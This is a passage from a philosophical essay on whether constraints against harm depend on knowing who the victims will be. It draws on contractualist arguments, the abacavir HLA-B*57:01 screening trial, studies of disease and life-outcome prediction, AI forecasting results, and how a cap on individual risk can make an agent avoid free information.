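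Steuwer's main argument is that contractualism requires us to justify our acts to each person individually. A president who addresses "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" is speaking to one particular person, though she doesn't know who. If she addresses "the Californian who is going to die, whoever it turns out to be" before the wheel has spun, she isn't speaking to anyone in particular. Bob could fairly ask for whose sake he must lose his leg. If the government spares the Californians, the wheel never spins, so nothing settles who would have died.

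He adds that the wheel's victim could not herself have demanded that Bob lose his leg, because each Californian would have to accept a 1 in 40 million risk of death to save it, for example by calling an ambulance that might skid out of control. If she may not put her own safety first, she can hardly complain that the government didn't.

Steuwer also thinks that Otsuka's way of counting makes the verdict depend on who makes the decision. Suppose a pollutant will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities add a chemical to the water, and the chemical gives each person an independent 1 in 40 million risk of death. If the state decides, there is a 63 per cent chance that someone will die. If Santa Barbara County decides for its 450,000 residents, the chance is just over 1 per cent. On the scale above, the strongest complaint against the chemical is 6.3 for the state and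 0.11 for the county. If losing a finger counts as 0.5, the state must not use the chemical and the county should. If every other county is as small, or splits into smaller authorities, all of California gets the chemical anyway. Steuwer asks who would be wronged if the state added the chemical but not if the counties did.

The example is a problem for anyone who looks for a single worst-off victim and discounts the harm to that victim by the chance that there will be one. A utilitarian adds up the risks and so gets the same answer for the state and the counties.

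### Ten balls

A wheel that drops ten balls is an awkward case for Steuwer. Each Californian's risk rises to 1 in 4 million, which is still tiny, so his view permits letting ten people die to save one person's leg. He admits that many people will find this hard to accept.

He argues that the opposite judgment fits badly with other things people believe. They would vaccinate everyone in California against a disease that causes a two-month limp, although the vaccine can be expected to kill ten people. They would save Bob's leg rather than spare everyone the limp. If they would also save ten unknown people rather than Bob's leg, their preferences are circular. Steuwer gives up the last of these preferences. An ex post contractualist would reject the vaccine and, to be consistent, many ordinary policies too.

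Like those who believe in constraints, Steuwer allows that the prohibition can be overridden when enough is at stake, so with enough balls it no longer protects Bob's leg.

### Lottery tickets and doomed pilots

Frick denies that the source of the uncertainty makes any moral difference. He compares a scratch card, which is already a winner or a loser, with a ticket that has the same odds in a lottery that a truly random device will decide. He can think of no good reason to refuse to swap the lottery ticket for the scratch card plus a little cash. He holds that a chance is valuable only because of the prize, so losing in one way is no worse than losing in the other.

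This seems right for buyers who can't see under the panel. But a perfect predictor would know exactly which scratch cards to buy, while knowing nothing useful about the random draw. If only the agent's evidence counts, as Frick thinks, a human who can't test the population should treat Dust like Wheel, but a perfect predictor has to treat them differently. The table shows who bears the burden in each case.

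| | Dust | Wheel | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otsuka | Bob | Bob | Bob |
| Steuwer | Bob | California | California |
| Frick's ex ante view, human agent | California | California | California |
| Frick's ex ante view, perfect predictor | Bob | California | California |

The knowledge-relative argument is therefore at its strongest on Frick's view, and even there it stops at Wheel.

Steuwer replies to Frick by asking what we can tell the losers. He adopts Broome's idea that people who lose out have a stronger complaint if they never had a chance of winning. The person whom the wheel kills had an excellent chance of surviving and was unlucky, whereas the person whom the dust kills was doomed. A raffle shows the appeal of this idea. Buyers might not care whether the organisers draw the winning ticket before or after the sale, as long as the odds are the same. But someone who later found out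 that her ticket had never been in the drum would feel cheated in a way that an ordinary loser would not.

Steuwer supports the distinction with a wartime story that Anatol Rapoport told but could not vouch for. Bomber crews at an Allied base in the Pacific had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. The commanders could have sent only half the planes, with more bombs and too little fuel to return, and chosen the pilots by lot. That would have cut the deaths from three quarters of the pilots to half, but nobody adopted the plan. In Steuwer's variation, all the pilots take off, and nobody knows which planes carry bombs until they reach the first target, where the planes without bombs turn back. As far as each pilot knows, his risk of dying is 50 per cent instead of 75. Steuwer finds this plan as repugnant as the original, and only his view forbids it. A contractualist who goes by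 the pilots' evidence would approve because every pilot's odds improve, and an ex post contractualist would approve because fewer pilots die.

Nir Eyal objects that we are repelled because the commanders, rather than the enemy, would be killing the pilots. Steuwer answers that he would feel the same if a saboteur had drained the fuel and the commanders merely declined to call the planes back. Even if he is right, the case is little help to an agent that can predict who will die. If the agent could foresee which planes the enemy would shoot down, it would be sending 75 identified pilots out of every 100 to their deaths under the ordinary plan and 50 under the other.

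### Settled by when?

Zameska points out that the same risk can count as objective or epistemic depending on when we consider it. Spinning a revolver's cylinder is a chance event. Once the cylinder has stopped, the bullet is either in line with the barrel or it isn't, and whoever then fires the gun just doesn't know where it is.

Wheel has the same feature. If the wheel spun overnight, behind a cover, and the government had only to release the ball in the morning, the victim would already be a definite person, and the case would be the same as Dust. Steuwer can accept this, because he requires each act to be justifiable when the agent performs it, and by morning the government would be dooming a particular person. But then the government may use a wheel that drops its ball immediately and may not use one that pauses first, and a pause seems too minor to make that difference.

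Zameska thinks the important uncertainty is whether there is a victim at all. Suppose an agent must either fire the revolver at a person or destroy an opaque box that has a one-sixth chance of containing someone. The chance of a death is the same, but Zameska would destroy the box, because if it is empty, firing the revolver imposes a risk on a real person for nobody's sake. He would give the person in front of the gun the same priority if a quantum device decided whether it fired, so it doesn't matter to him whether the person's fate is already settled. By this test the victim in Wheel should count in full, since someone is sure to be in that position, while in Guns there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody will be.

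Zameska acknowledges that this priority seems to favour destroying the box even if it might contain a hundred people, a result he finds unattractive. He attributes it to contractualism's refusal to add up complaints, which causes similar problems when no risk is involved.

### Chance in a deterministic world

If the laws of physics are deterministic, the past determines every death, so Wheel and Guns could not happen. Steuwer replies that a process can be deterministic at one level of description and chancy at another. Sciences such as genetics and meteorology use probabilistic laws to explain events. His best example is the statistical mechanics of melting ice, because our ignorance can't explain why ice melts.

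Steuwer holds that the level of description that matters in ethics is the one we use for agents and their choices. Suppose a coin lands heads if someone flips it with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons, and tails if the force is between 0.18349 and 0.18352. Nobody can choose to flip a coin with a force in either range. People can only choose to flip the coin, which gives heads with some probability. By the same reasoning, he classifies deaths from traffic, construction and aviation as objectively chancy, and so as permissible risks, but a lethal allergic reaction as already settled.

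But this argument relies on what humans can do. Suppose a predictor could calculate, from the position of every car and the habits of every pedestrian, that dimming the street lights will kill Alice next Thursday. If the human level of description is still the right one, Alice's death is still a matter of chance, her complaint is still tiny, and the predictor may dim the lights knowing that she will die. That seems hard to justify to Alice. If the right level instead depends on the agent's own options and abilities, Alice's complaint counts in full against the predictor and hardly at all against the council. The second answer is much more plausible, but it brings back the knowledge-relative view for a large class of ordinary risks.

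If any risks are fundamentally random, no forecaster could predict whom they will harm. Other risks may be random only at the level of detail available to humans, and it is an open question how many of their victims a better forecaster could identify in advance.

### When there is no fact about whom one would have harmed

In *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, Hare (2012) starts from the idea that an agent who acts wrongly often wrongs a particular person. If I feed you contaminated meat or ignore your distress signal, I wrong you. But an agent who fails to help a beneficiary whose identity is not yet settled seems to wrong no particular person.

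Steuwer gives a simplified version of one of Hare's cases. You can go north and save one person for certain, or go south and flip an indeterministic coin that decides which of two people you save. If you go north, both people in the south die. Neither can say "you would have saved me", because you never flipped the coin and there is no fact about how it would have landed. Philosophers call this an open counterfactual. Each can complain only that you took away a 50 per cent chance of being saved. Steuwer still thinks you should save the person whose identity is unsettled over the identified one. He argues that the two complaints from the south, along with the unfairness of giving one person all the chances, outweigh the complaint of the person in the north.

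Hare uses open counterfactuals to defend a preference for identified people. Żuradzki illustrates the argument with a case in which five women are in danger. If nobody acts, Alice will die, and so will one of the other four. An agent can save Alice or prevent the other death, but not both.

- Saving Alice is very good for one person.
- Preventing the other death is not very good for anyone in particular, if there is no fact about which of the four would have died. It raises each one's chance of survival from 75 to 100 per cent, which is moderately good for four people.

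Hare holds that, other things being equal, we should concentrate good effects on one person rather than spread them thinly, and spread bad effects rather than concentrate them. The agent should therefore save Alice. The argument fails if one of the four has a gene that already marks her as the victim, because saving her would then also be very good for one person.

Open counterfactuals affect harm differently, because they leave the victim's identity unsettled only if the government doesn't spin the wheel. Nobody can then say whom it spared. If the wheel spins and the ball kills Maria, she is a definite victim, who would be alive if it had not spun. Someone who thinks that spinning the wheel would break a constraint can therefore point to a victim afterwards but not beforehand. Steuwer doesn't think the later victim helps, because whether an act is justifiable shouldn't depend on whether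 the agent goes on to perform it.

The gap can also arise in cases of harm when every option is risky. Suppose an agent must toss one of two random coins, and either coin will kill Ann if it lands heads and Ben if it lands tails. The agent tosses the first coin and Ann dies. On a common account, an event harms people to the extent that it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. It is then unclear whether choosing the first coin harmed Ann, because there is no fact about whether the second coin would have killed her. *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* (Peet and Pitcovski 2022) presents such indeterminacy as a puzzle for that account.

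Żuradzki thinks these cases also occur outside philosophy. He finds it reasonable to assume that, after a mass vaccination, there is no fact about exactly who would have died without it, and he suspects the same is true of much preventive medicine.

### A forecast for each option

According to the third premise of the numbered argument, a good enough predictor knows who will be harmed. To know this, the predictor needs more than a list of everyone who will die this year. Suppose Alice and Bob will die if a factory runs. If it closes, its workers will commute along a dangerous road, and Bob and Carl will die. Running the factory instead of closing it kills Alice, saves Carl and makes no difference to Bob. An agent who knew only that Alice and Bob were going to die would count Bob as a victim of the factory and overlook Carl.

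The predictor needs a separate forecast for each option, because a single forecast of what will happen already includes the agent's decision, which an agent who is still deliberating can't take as given. The victims of running the factory are the people who would be harmed if it runs but not if it closes. If chance affects who would be harmed under either option, there is no definite list of people harmed for that option, and the agent can have only a probability for each person.

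Acting on a forecast can also change who is harmed. Suppose an agent predicts that a car will hit Carol at a dark junction if the council dims the lights. The agent warns her, and she stays at home. Instead of stopping after hitting Carol, the driver continues to the next junction and hits Dan. "Dim the lights" and "dim the lights and warn Carol" are different options with different victims, so the agent needs a forecast for each, and another for the option of warning Dan too.

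This instability could help an agent that could predict the outcome despite it. In the factory with independent risks of 1 in 500,000, there is a 13.5 per cent chance that nobody dies. If the victims depended on small details such as the wind and who was out of doors, each possible start time would carry that chance separately, and about one in seven would kill nobody. The agent could look for one of those times, while a human owner would have to choose without knowing which they were. The search would not help with the solvent that kills people because of their genes, since the same ten residents would die whichever time was chosen.

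### Experiments with recipients already chosen

People seem to respond to whether a victim has already been chosen, even when they learn nothing about that person. Small and Loewenstein (2003) tested this in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, with students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student in a group began with $10 in tokens, and half of the group lost theirs in a draw. Each student who kept the money drew a number from a bag to be paired with one who had lost it, and could give that student any part of the $10. Some drew the number before deciding how much to give, and the others drew it immediately afterwards. Nobody found out which student a number belonged to.

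Those who had already drawn gave $3.42 on average, and those who had yet to draw gave $2.12. The share who gave nothing was similar in both groups (15 and 19 per cent), but 46 per cent of the first group gave at least half of their money, compared with 19 per cent of the second.

In the second study, the researchers paid 234 people in public places around the city $5 to fill in an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses for poor families. The letter described four families on the waiting list. In one version the charity *had chosen* which family would get the next house, and in the other it *would choose*. Neither version revealed which family. People gave $2.93 on average when the family had been chosen and $2.33 when it had not. The share who gave something was 69.5 per cent when the family had been chosen and 56.9 per cent when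 it had not.

Small and Loewenstein checked whether a charity that had not yet chosen a family seemed less trustworthy, or its families less needy. Another 42 students rated the two letters almost identically on both points. They also reported about as much sympathy for the family in either version, so the researchers don't claim to know what causes the effect. The evidence for the effect is moderate, because the samples are small and the difference in the second study is barely statistically significant.

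These results do not support Steuwer's distinction, because the experiments did not vary the factor he thinks matters. In the laboratory study, the students who lost had already lost in both conditions. All that remained open was which of them a given donor would be paired with, so no one's loss was more settled in one condition than in the other. In the charity study, the family was to be chosen by need, and the families' needs were the same in both versions of the letter. The identity of the "undetermined" family was therefore probably settled already, like that of the victim in Dust, yet people still gave less. They may have been responding to whether somebody had made a decision.

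Żuradzki knows of no experiment that separates victims whom an agent merely can't identify from victims whose identity is not yet settled. Such an experiment would have to compare cases like Dust and Wheel, and it would have to be about harming. Small and Loewenstein studied gifts of a few dollars, and according to Żuradzki the matching reluctance to harm identified people is less well documented. Even a clear result would only show how widely people share Steuwer's intuition or Otsuka's. Donors gave more when they had already drawn the recipient's number than when it was still in the bag. It is hard to think of any moral reason for this difference, so it is, if anything, a reason to be suspicious of the intuition.

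## How well individual victims can be predicted today

The solvent owner's first forecast narrowed ten deaths to 1,000 carriers of a genetic marker. Doctors who treat HIV have a real forecast like this for the drug abacavir. Before they had it, 5 to 8 per cent of patients who took the drug reacted within six weeks, with symptoms such as fever, rash and nausea that grew worse as they kept taking it. The symptoms clear up quickly once the patient stops, but *Human leukocyte antigen pharmacogenetics in infectious diseases*, a 2026 review, warns that restarting the drug can be fatal. In 2002 two research groups independently linked the reaction to HLA-B\*57:01, a variant of an immune-system gene.

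*HLA-B\*5701 Screening for Hypersensitivity to Abacavir* (Mallal, Phillips and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial called PREDICT-1, which tested whether screening for the variant could prevent the reaction. The researchers randomly assigned 1,956 patients in 19 countries to two groups. They tested the first group beforehand and kept carriers off abacavir. The second group took abacavir without a prior test, as was then normal, and the researchers checked their blood for the variant only at the end. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was in which group.

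Fever and rash have many causes, and in earlier blind trials doctors had diagnosed the reaction in 2 to 7 per cent of patients who weren't taking abacavir. The researchers therefore also put a patch containing the drug on the skin of patients with a suspected reaction, to see whether the immune system responded. Doctors diagnosed the reaction in 3.4 per cent of the screened group and 7.8 per cent of the unscreened group. The patch test confirmed none of the cases in the screened group and 23 in the unscreened group, or 2.7 per cent of the unscreened patients the researchers could assess.

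GlaxoSmithKline, which made the drug, paid for the trial, and Mallal owned a company with a patent pending on the test. But the trial was randomised and blind, and bias is unlikely to explain a result of 0 against 23.

The unscreened group also shows how much a positive test tells a doctor, because its carriers took the drug:

| | Carriers of the variant | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed reaction | 23 | 0 |
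| No confirmed reaction | 25 | 794 |

Everyone with a confirmed reaction had the variant, but slightly more than half of the people with the variant had no confirmed reaction. Mallal and colleagues conclude that the variant is necessary for the reaction but not sufficient. Someone who lacks a necessary condition is safe, so the test can clear 94 per cent of patients in a population like the trial's. Someone who has it may still lack whatever else the reaction requires, which the test doesn't detect. (Even the clearance isn't quite absolute, since no reactions among 794 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 200.)

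Before the test, every patient's risk of a confirmed reaction is 2.7 per cent. Afterwards, it is about 48 per cent for carriers and close to zero for everyone else. The test result raises the highest individual probability about seventeen-fold, while the expected number of reactions stays the same.

A carrier's risk is also very close to the threshold of one half that Tarsney derived for simple cases. It is just below one half if we count only the reactions that the patch test confirmed. If we count every reaction that doctors diagnosed, 30 of 49 carriers reacted, or 61 per cent, and Mallal and colleagues' best estimate is 58 per cent. Whether a constraint that took effect at 50 per cent would protect carriers therefore depends on how doctors define a reaction.

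Doctors don't require a 50 per cent risk of a reaction before withholding abacavir, because they can give carriers another drug. Mallal and colleagues estimate that screening 100 patients prevents about four diagnoses of hypersensitivity and denies abacavir to two people who would have tolerated it. When *Diagnostic Test Criteria for HLA Genotyping to Prevent Drug Hypersensitivity Reactions* reviewed HLA tests in 2020, abacavir was the only drug whose label required one before treatment.

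### Calibration and discrimination

Statisticians distinguish between a forecaster's calibration and its discrimination. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so that of the people it gives a 7 per cent risk, 7 in every 100 are harmed. Discrimination is how well its forecasts separate the people who will be harmed from those who won't. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen victim was given a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-victim, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

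Suppose 20 people out of 1,000 will be harmed, and 14 of them belong to an identifiable group of 200. The table compares four forecasts.

| Forecast | Victims predicted | Calibrated? | AUC | Highest individual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for everyone | 20 | Yes | 0.50 | 2% |
| 7% for the group of 200, 0.75% for the other 800 | 20 | Yes | 0.76 | 7% |
| 70% for the group of 200, 7.5% for the other 800 | 200 | No | 0.76 | 70% |
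| 100% for the 20 victims, 0% for everyone else | 20 | Yes | 1.00 | 100% |

There are 20 × 980 = 19,600 ways to pair a victim with a non-victim. The second forecast gives the victim the higher risk in 14 × 794 = 11,116 of these pairs and the same risk in 7,368. Ties count as half, so its AUC is (11,116 + 3,684) / 19,600 ≈ 0.76.

The first forecaster predicts the total number of victims exactly but knows nothing about who they are. The third ranks people as well as the second does but predicts ten times too many victims. Anyone who kept count of past victims could correct that error by dividing every forecast by ten. Poor discrimination is harder to correct because doing so requires new information about the individuals.

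An AUC can also make a forecast look better than it is when the harm is rare. The abacavir test has an AUC of about 0.98 for confirmed reactions because nearly all pairs of a victim and a non-victim include someone the test cleared, but most of the carriers it flags would not have had a reaction. The second forecast, with an AUC of 0.76, is much weaker. In its high-risk group, 186 of the 200 people will not be harmed, and 6 of the 20 victims are among the people who seemed fairly safe.

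### Forecasting illness

That second forecast has about the same AUC as Delphi-2M, one of the broadest models for predicting disease. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. They adapted the design of a language model to take a person's diagnoses in order instead of words, with the age at which each occurred, along with sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. The model estimates how likely each of more than 1,000 diseases, and death, is to come next, and when. They trained it on data from about 400,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study.

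Delphi-2M's average AUC within groups of the same age and sex was 0.76, but its performance varied widely between diseases. It added little to what age and sex already indicate about asthma and arthrosis, and it predicted diabetes less well than a single blood marker that doctors already use. Its AUC for death was 0.97.

The figure for death is less useful than it looks for finding the victims of a diffuse risk. It concerns the next event in someone's record, and Shmatko and colleagues note that such events often follow from an acute illness in the preceding weeks or months. For one patient, a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer raised the predicted death rate almost ten-thousandfold. The model probably predicts death well largely because it recognises people who are already gravely ill.

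Accuracy also falls when models forecast further ahead or are applied to a different population. Delphi-2M's average AUC dropped to 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead, and to 0.67 when the researchers applied it unchanged to 1.9 million Danes. Short-term forecasts can be weak too. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) describes a model that forecasts cancer patients' complications from their routine test results. Its AUC was 0.682 for diagnoses within ten days and declined gradually as the researchers extended the window towards two years.

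In another experiment, Shmatko and colleagues gave Delphi-2M the records of more than 63,000 people up to age 60, had it generate one possible future for each, and compared those futures with what happened. Across the whole group, predicted rates of disease at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the real ones. But for individuals, about 17 per cent of the generated diagnoses were correct in the first year and less than 14 per cent twenty years later, compared with 12 to 13 per cent using age and sex alone. Shmatko and colleagues say that chance strongly influences the predictions and that they are compatible with a range of outcomes for any one person.

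A large relative risk can be misleading because the absolute risk may still be low. For one participant, a series of digestive illnesses raised the predicted risk of pancreatic cancer 19-fold. If the disease struck, say, 1 in 5,000 people of that age each year, the participant's annual risk would still be about 1 in 260.

Length of life is even harder to predict from social circumstances. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (2026) followed people from a single birth cohort, so that differences in age couldn't help the prediction. The paper found large differences in longevity between social groups, but social and demographic traits explained less than 2 per cent of the variation between individuals.

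### Why life outcomes resist prediction

Outside medicine, the best-known test of individual forecasting is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). The organisers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of 4,242 American families, from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether the main carer had lost a job.

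The organisers scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than predicting the average for everyone. The second forecast in the table above has an R² of about 0.03, and the abacavir test about 0.46. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

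The errors were small for families who kept their homes and jobs and large for the victims, those who were evicted or laid off. The organisers could not improve the predictions much by combining entries, because the teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

The poor predictions do not seem to be explained by the choice of six outcomes or the methods of the time. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Using a single variable typically gave an R² only 0.01 lower. The most predictable outcomes included height, weight, skin colour, household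 income and whether the child's parents were married, most of which change slowly.

Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and, so far, only half of the families, and they leave open whether newer kinds of model would do better. Dutch researchers have tested some newer models on a far larger scale, though to predict births, which aren't a harm. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), competing teams used government records on about six million people to predict who would have a child within three years. The best model identified 64 per cent of the people who had a child, and 55 per cent of the people it flagged had one. A fine-tuned language model and a model similar in design to Delphi-2M did slightly worse than an established method based on decision trees. Adding data beyond about 100,000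 people hardly improved the predictions.

A second contest used a survey of fewer than 1,400 people that asked whether they intended to have children. Of the people the best model flagged, 91 per cent had a child, although the model missed a third of the births. Asking people a relevant question improved prediction more than millions of extra records did. Forecasters can't use a similar question to predict who will be hit by a car, because people don't intend to be hit.

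Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, tried to find out what the Fragile Families teams had missed. They divide the expected error of a prediction into two parts. If Y is the outcome, X is everything recorded about a person, and f(X) is the prediction, then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The second term on the right is learning error, the error in the model's estimate of the average outcome for people with a given record. More data and better methods can reduce it. The first term is the variation in outcomes among people whose records are identical. Lundberg and colleagues call it irreducible error, because no method can remove it while the records stay the same.

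The researchers then interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse at school than the best model predicted. Bella had a happy childhood until her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed, after which her grades collapsed. Charles, who attended an online school, spent one term working in the basement, where he played video games. The survey happened to measure his grades that term, and his average was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs. Both the death and the move to the basement happened after the last data that the prediction teams could use.

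"Irreducible" here means uncertain given a particular set of records, not random. On the knowledge-relative view, a victim is statistical in the same sense. Somebody with the father's medical records might have seen his death coming, and Bella's results would then have been easier to predict. But forecasting Bella's grades would require first forecasting her father's death and then her mother's response to it, and each step adds error.

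Sivak and colleagues tried to measure how much biological luck limits the prediction of births. They simulated a population in which only age, partnership, intentions and the chances of conception, miscarriage and failed contraception determined who had a child. In their simulated version of the survey, a model given everything except how those chances turned out identified between 83 and 99 per cent of the births, depending on how many pregnancies they attributed to failed contraception. The best model on the real data identified 66 per cent. Biological luck therefore explains only part of the shortfall, and some of it may not be objective chance, because details that nobody measures may settle the outcome in advance.

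### Forecasting world events

AI systems have improved much faster at predicting public events. Forecasts are usually judged by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives results from 2024 on ForecastBench, a running set of forecasting questions. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting, scored 0.096, the general public 0.121, and the best language models between 0.122 and 0.136.

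In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. By July the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems matched superforecasters on its questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that others came second and fifth.

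*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an article in the newsletter Telling the Future by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, explains that "level" in the July result means the two groups were statistically indistinguishable. It compares tournament wins to exhibition matches and notes that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident and sometimes misapply probability. Even so, its author now thinks AI forecasters are close to the best humans, after thinking a year earlier that they couldn't compete.

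The questions in these contests are mostly about whether something will happen or how much of it there will be. Forecasters have predicted whether an American state would restrict data centres and where the Pope would travel. The Pope is a particular person, but his plans are reported in newsletters. None of these questions resembles asking which of a million residents will react to a solvent. An AI system that matched the superforecasters might estimate very accurately how many people a factory would kill and still, like the solvent owner at the start, be unable to predict which people.

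A forecaster can get a good Brier score without being able to tell who will be harmed. The forecaster who gives all 1,000 people in the table a 2 per cent risk scores 0.0196, about five times better than the superforecasters' 0.096, because almost everyone is safe. Brier scores can be compared only between forecasters who answer the same questions.

An agent choosing between options also needs to predict what would happen under each, and the ability to do so is less well established. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from late 2026, says AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash, they did significantly worse. Experts consulted for the post said AI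 was probably still behind superforecasters on such questions. Even a correct conditional forecast may not tell an agent what its choice would cause, because two events can be correlated without one causing the other.

### Harms whose victims are partly identifiable

Reactions to abacavir are unusually easy to predict because one inherited trait accounts for much of the difference between patients who react and those who don't, and a blood test can detect it. Reactions to other drugs, vaccines or chemicals could be as predictable if they had as strong a genetic cause. But researchers linked the trait to abacavir reactions only after patients had fallen ill. When a risk is new, there are no earlier victims to learn from, so a forecaster would have to work out who was vulnerable from biology alone.

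When an illness has many causes, forecasters can already place people in higher and lower risk groups and recognise some of those who are close to death, but this doesn't identify the victims of a particular act. To name the people a factory's fumes will kill, a forecaster would have to separate those who will develop lung disease because of the fumes from those who would develop it anyway. Delphi-2M wasn't built to do this, and Shmatko and colleagues warn against treating the patterns it finds as causes that someone could act on.

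Evictions, job losses and accidents are harder to predict. A council that dims its street lights could identify a victim in advance only if it knew, months ahead, where one pedestrian and one driver would be at the same moment. Charles's grades depended on something as minor as which room he worked in. For such harms, today's forecasts give nearly everyone a small risk, so the victims are still statistical in practice, even if the facts already determine who they will be.

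So with current forecasts, a constraint that applies only when the agent knows who will be harmed would hardly ever apply to a diffuse risk. A cap on individual risk, like the one the solvent exceeded after the first forecast, is more sensitive to forecasts, because sorting people into risk groups is enough to put some of them over the limit.

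## Choosing not to know, and the duty to find out

If a constraint depends on what the agent knows, the agent can sometimes escape it by not finding out. Suppose one free query to a forecaster would now give the solvent owner the names of the ten residents who will die, but the owner doesn't run it. The owner is certain that ten people will die and that their names are available, but doesn't know who any of them are, so on the knowledge-relative view the factory may keep running. Broome's government was in the same position, since it could approve its project as long as nobody opened the sealed box.

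### When a test costs too much

Frick would excuse an agent who could identify the doomed children only by paying for a very expensive test. Suppose we could expect the agent to spend at most £10 million on it. If the test costs slightly more, the agent may vaccinate everyone, and 1,000 children die. If it costs slightly less, the agent has to run the test. Once the agent has the names, the vaccine is no different from Vaccine 3, so the agent must use Vaccine 1, which leaves every child with a paralysed leg. The cheaper test lowers each child's expected welfare from 9.99 to 8.

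This wouldn't happen if Clara were the only patient. An agent who could test her for free would give her Vaccine 1 if the test showed that the other vaccine would fail, which would raise her expected welfare from 9.99 to 9.998. Testing is in a patient's interest when the agent can act on that patient's result, as doctors do when they give carriers of the abacavir variant another drug. In Frick's case, the agent can produce only one vaccine and so can't help the children on the list without harming all the others.

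When the test costs nothing, the agent can't tell a child that finding out would have been too expensive. It could still truthfully say that finding out was against the child's interests, given the odds at the time, but that would be much less comfortable to say to the parents of a child who has died.

### Why free information is usually welcome

Refusing free information normally looks irrational. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice for an agent who maximises expected value. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the same argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and adds that Frank Ramsey had also anticipated it in an unpublished note.

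Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* gives the example of a race between two horses, A and B, which seem equally likely to win. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, so the best choice is not to bet. But A has a 3 in 4 chance of winning if it rains, B has a 3 in 4 chance if the sun shines, and rain and sunshine are equally likely. Someone who first listens to an accurate weather report can back the likelier winner, and the bet is then worth an average of 3/4 × $1 − 1/4 × $2 = $0.25.

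To see why this holds in general, let q(s) be the probability that the information comes out as s. Let V(f | s) be the expected value of option f once the agent has learned s, and V(f) its expected value beforehand, which is the average of V(f | s) over all the outcomes. Then

Σ q(s) × (the highest V(f | s) of any option) ≥ the highest V(f) of any option

The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The two are equal only if some option is best whatever the agent learns. The same reasoning showed that information raises the highest individual risk on average, because both quantities are maximums. A higher maximum benefits an agent who picks the best option, but it makes it harder for an agent to keep the highest individual risk low.

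Good's theorem assumes that learning changes the agent's beliefs but not its options or the value of each outcome. It also assumes that the agent is certain it will revise its beliefs correctly. Neth thinks nobody should be certain of that, so a rational person may sometimes refuse free information, for instance from a charming stranger at the racecourse who may be trying to mislead them. The theorem also fails when one agent decides whether another should learn more before choosing.

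### Paying to stay ignorant

Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020), in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, show that the theorem also fails for agents bound by a cap on probability. For example, a manager who must repair a structure if its probability of failure is too high may rationally pay to avoid a free inspection. Good's proof relies on an informed agent always being able to do what it would have done without the information. The cap can remove that option, because an inspection that raises the estimated probability above the limit forces the manager to make a repair they would otherwise have skipped.

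The solvent example shows how much ignorance can be worth. Suppose the owner wants to maximize the residents' total welfare but must obey the cap of 1 in 10,000 on anyone's risk of death. Running the factory is a net gain of 49,900 (50,000 less 100 for the ten deaths). The table also includes a case where the owner could move the ten out of the area, at a loss of 1 to each.

| | Doesn't look | Looks, and can only run or close | Looks, and can move the ten away |
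|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 49,900 | 49,900 | 49,990 |
| Cap of 1 in 10,000 | 49,900 | 0 | 49,990 |

Without a cap, seeing the list never makes the outcome worse, and it helps if the owner can move the ten people. With a cap, it helps just as much if the owner can move them, but if not, the owner has to close and the outcome is 49,900 worse. An owner who can't move them would therefore give up anything worth less than 49,900, the equivalent of 4,990 deaths on the same scale, to avoid seeing the list.

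Moving the cap doesn't help, because any rule that lets the factory run without the list but not with it gives an owner who wants to run it a reason not to find out who will be harmed.

A cap can also make nearly useless information valuable. Suppose one resident's estimated risk is 1.01 in 10,000 and everyone else is below the limit. The owner would learn almost nothing about that person from a test that is equally likely to move the estimate to 0.99 or 1.03. But the test is worth about 25,000 to the owner because it gives an even chance of being allowed to run the factory.

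Pozzi and colleagues mention a real environmental clean-up project whose managers took few field samples to reduce the chance that the samples would contradict a computer model that predicted success.

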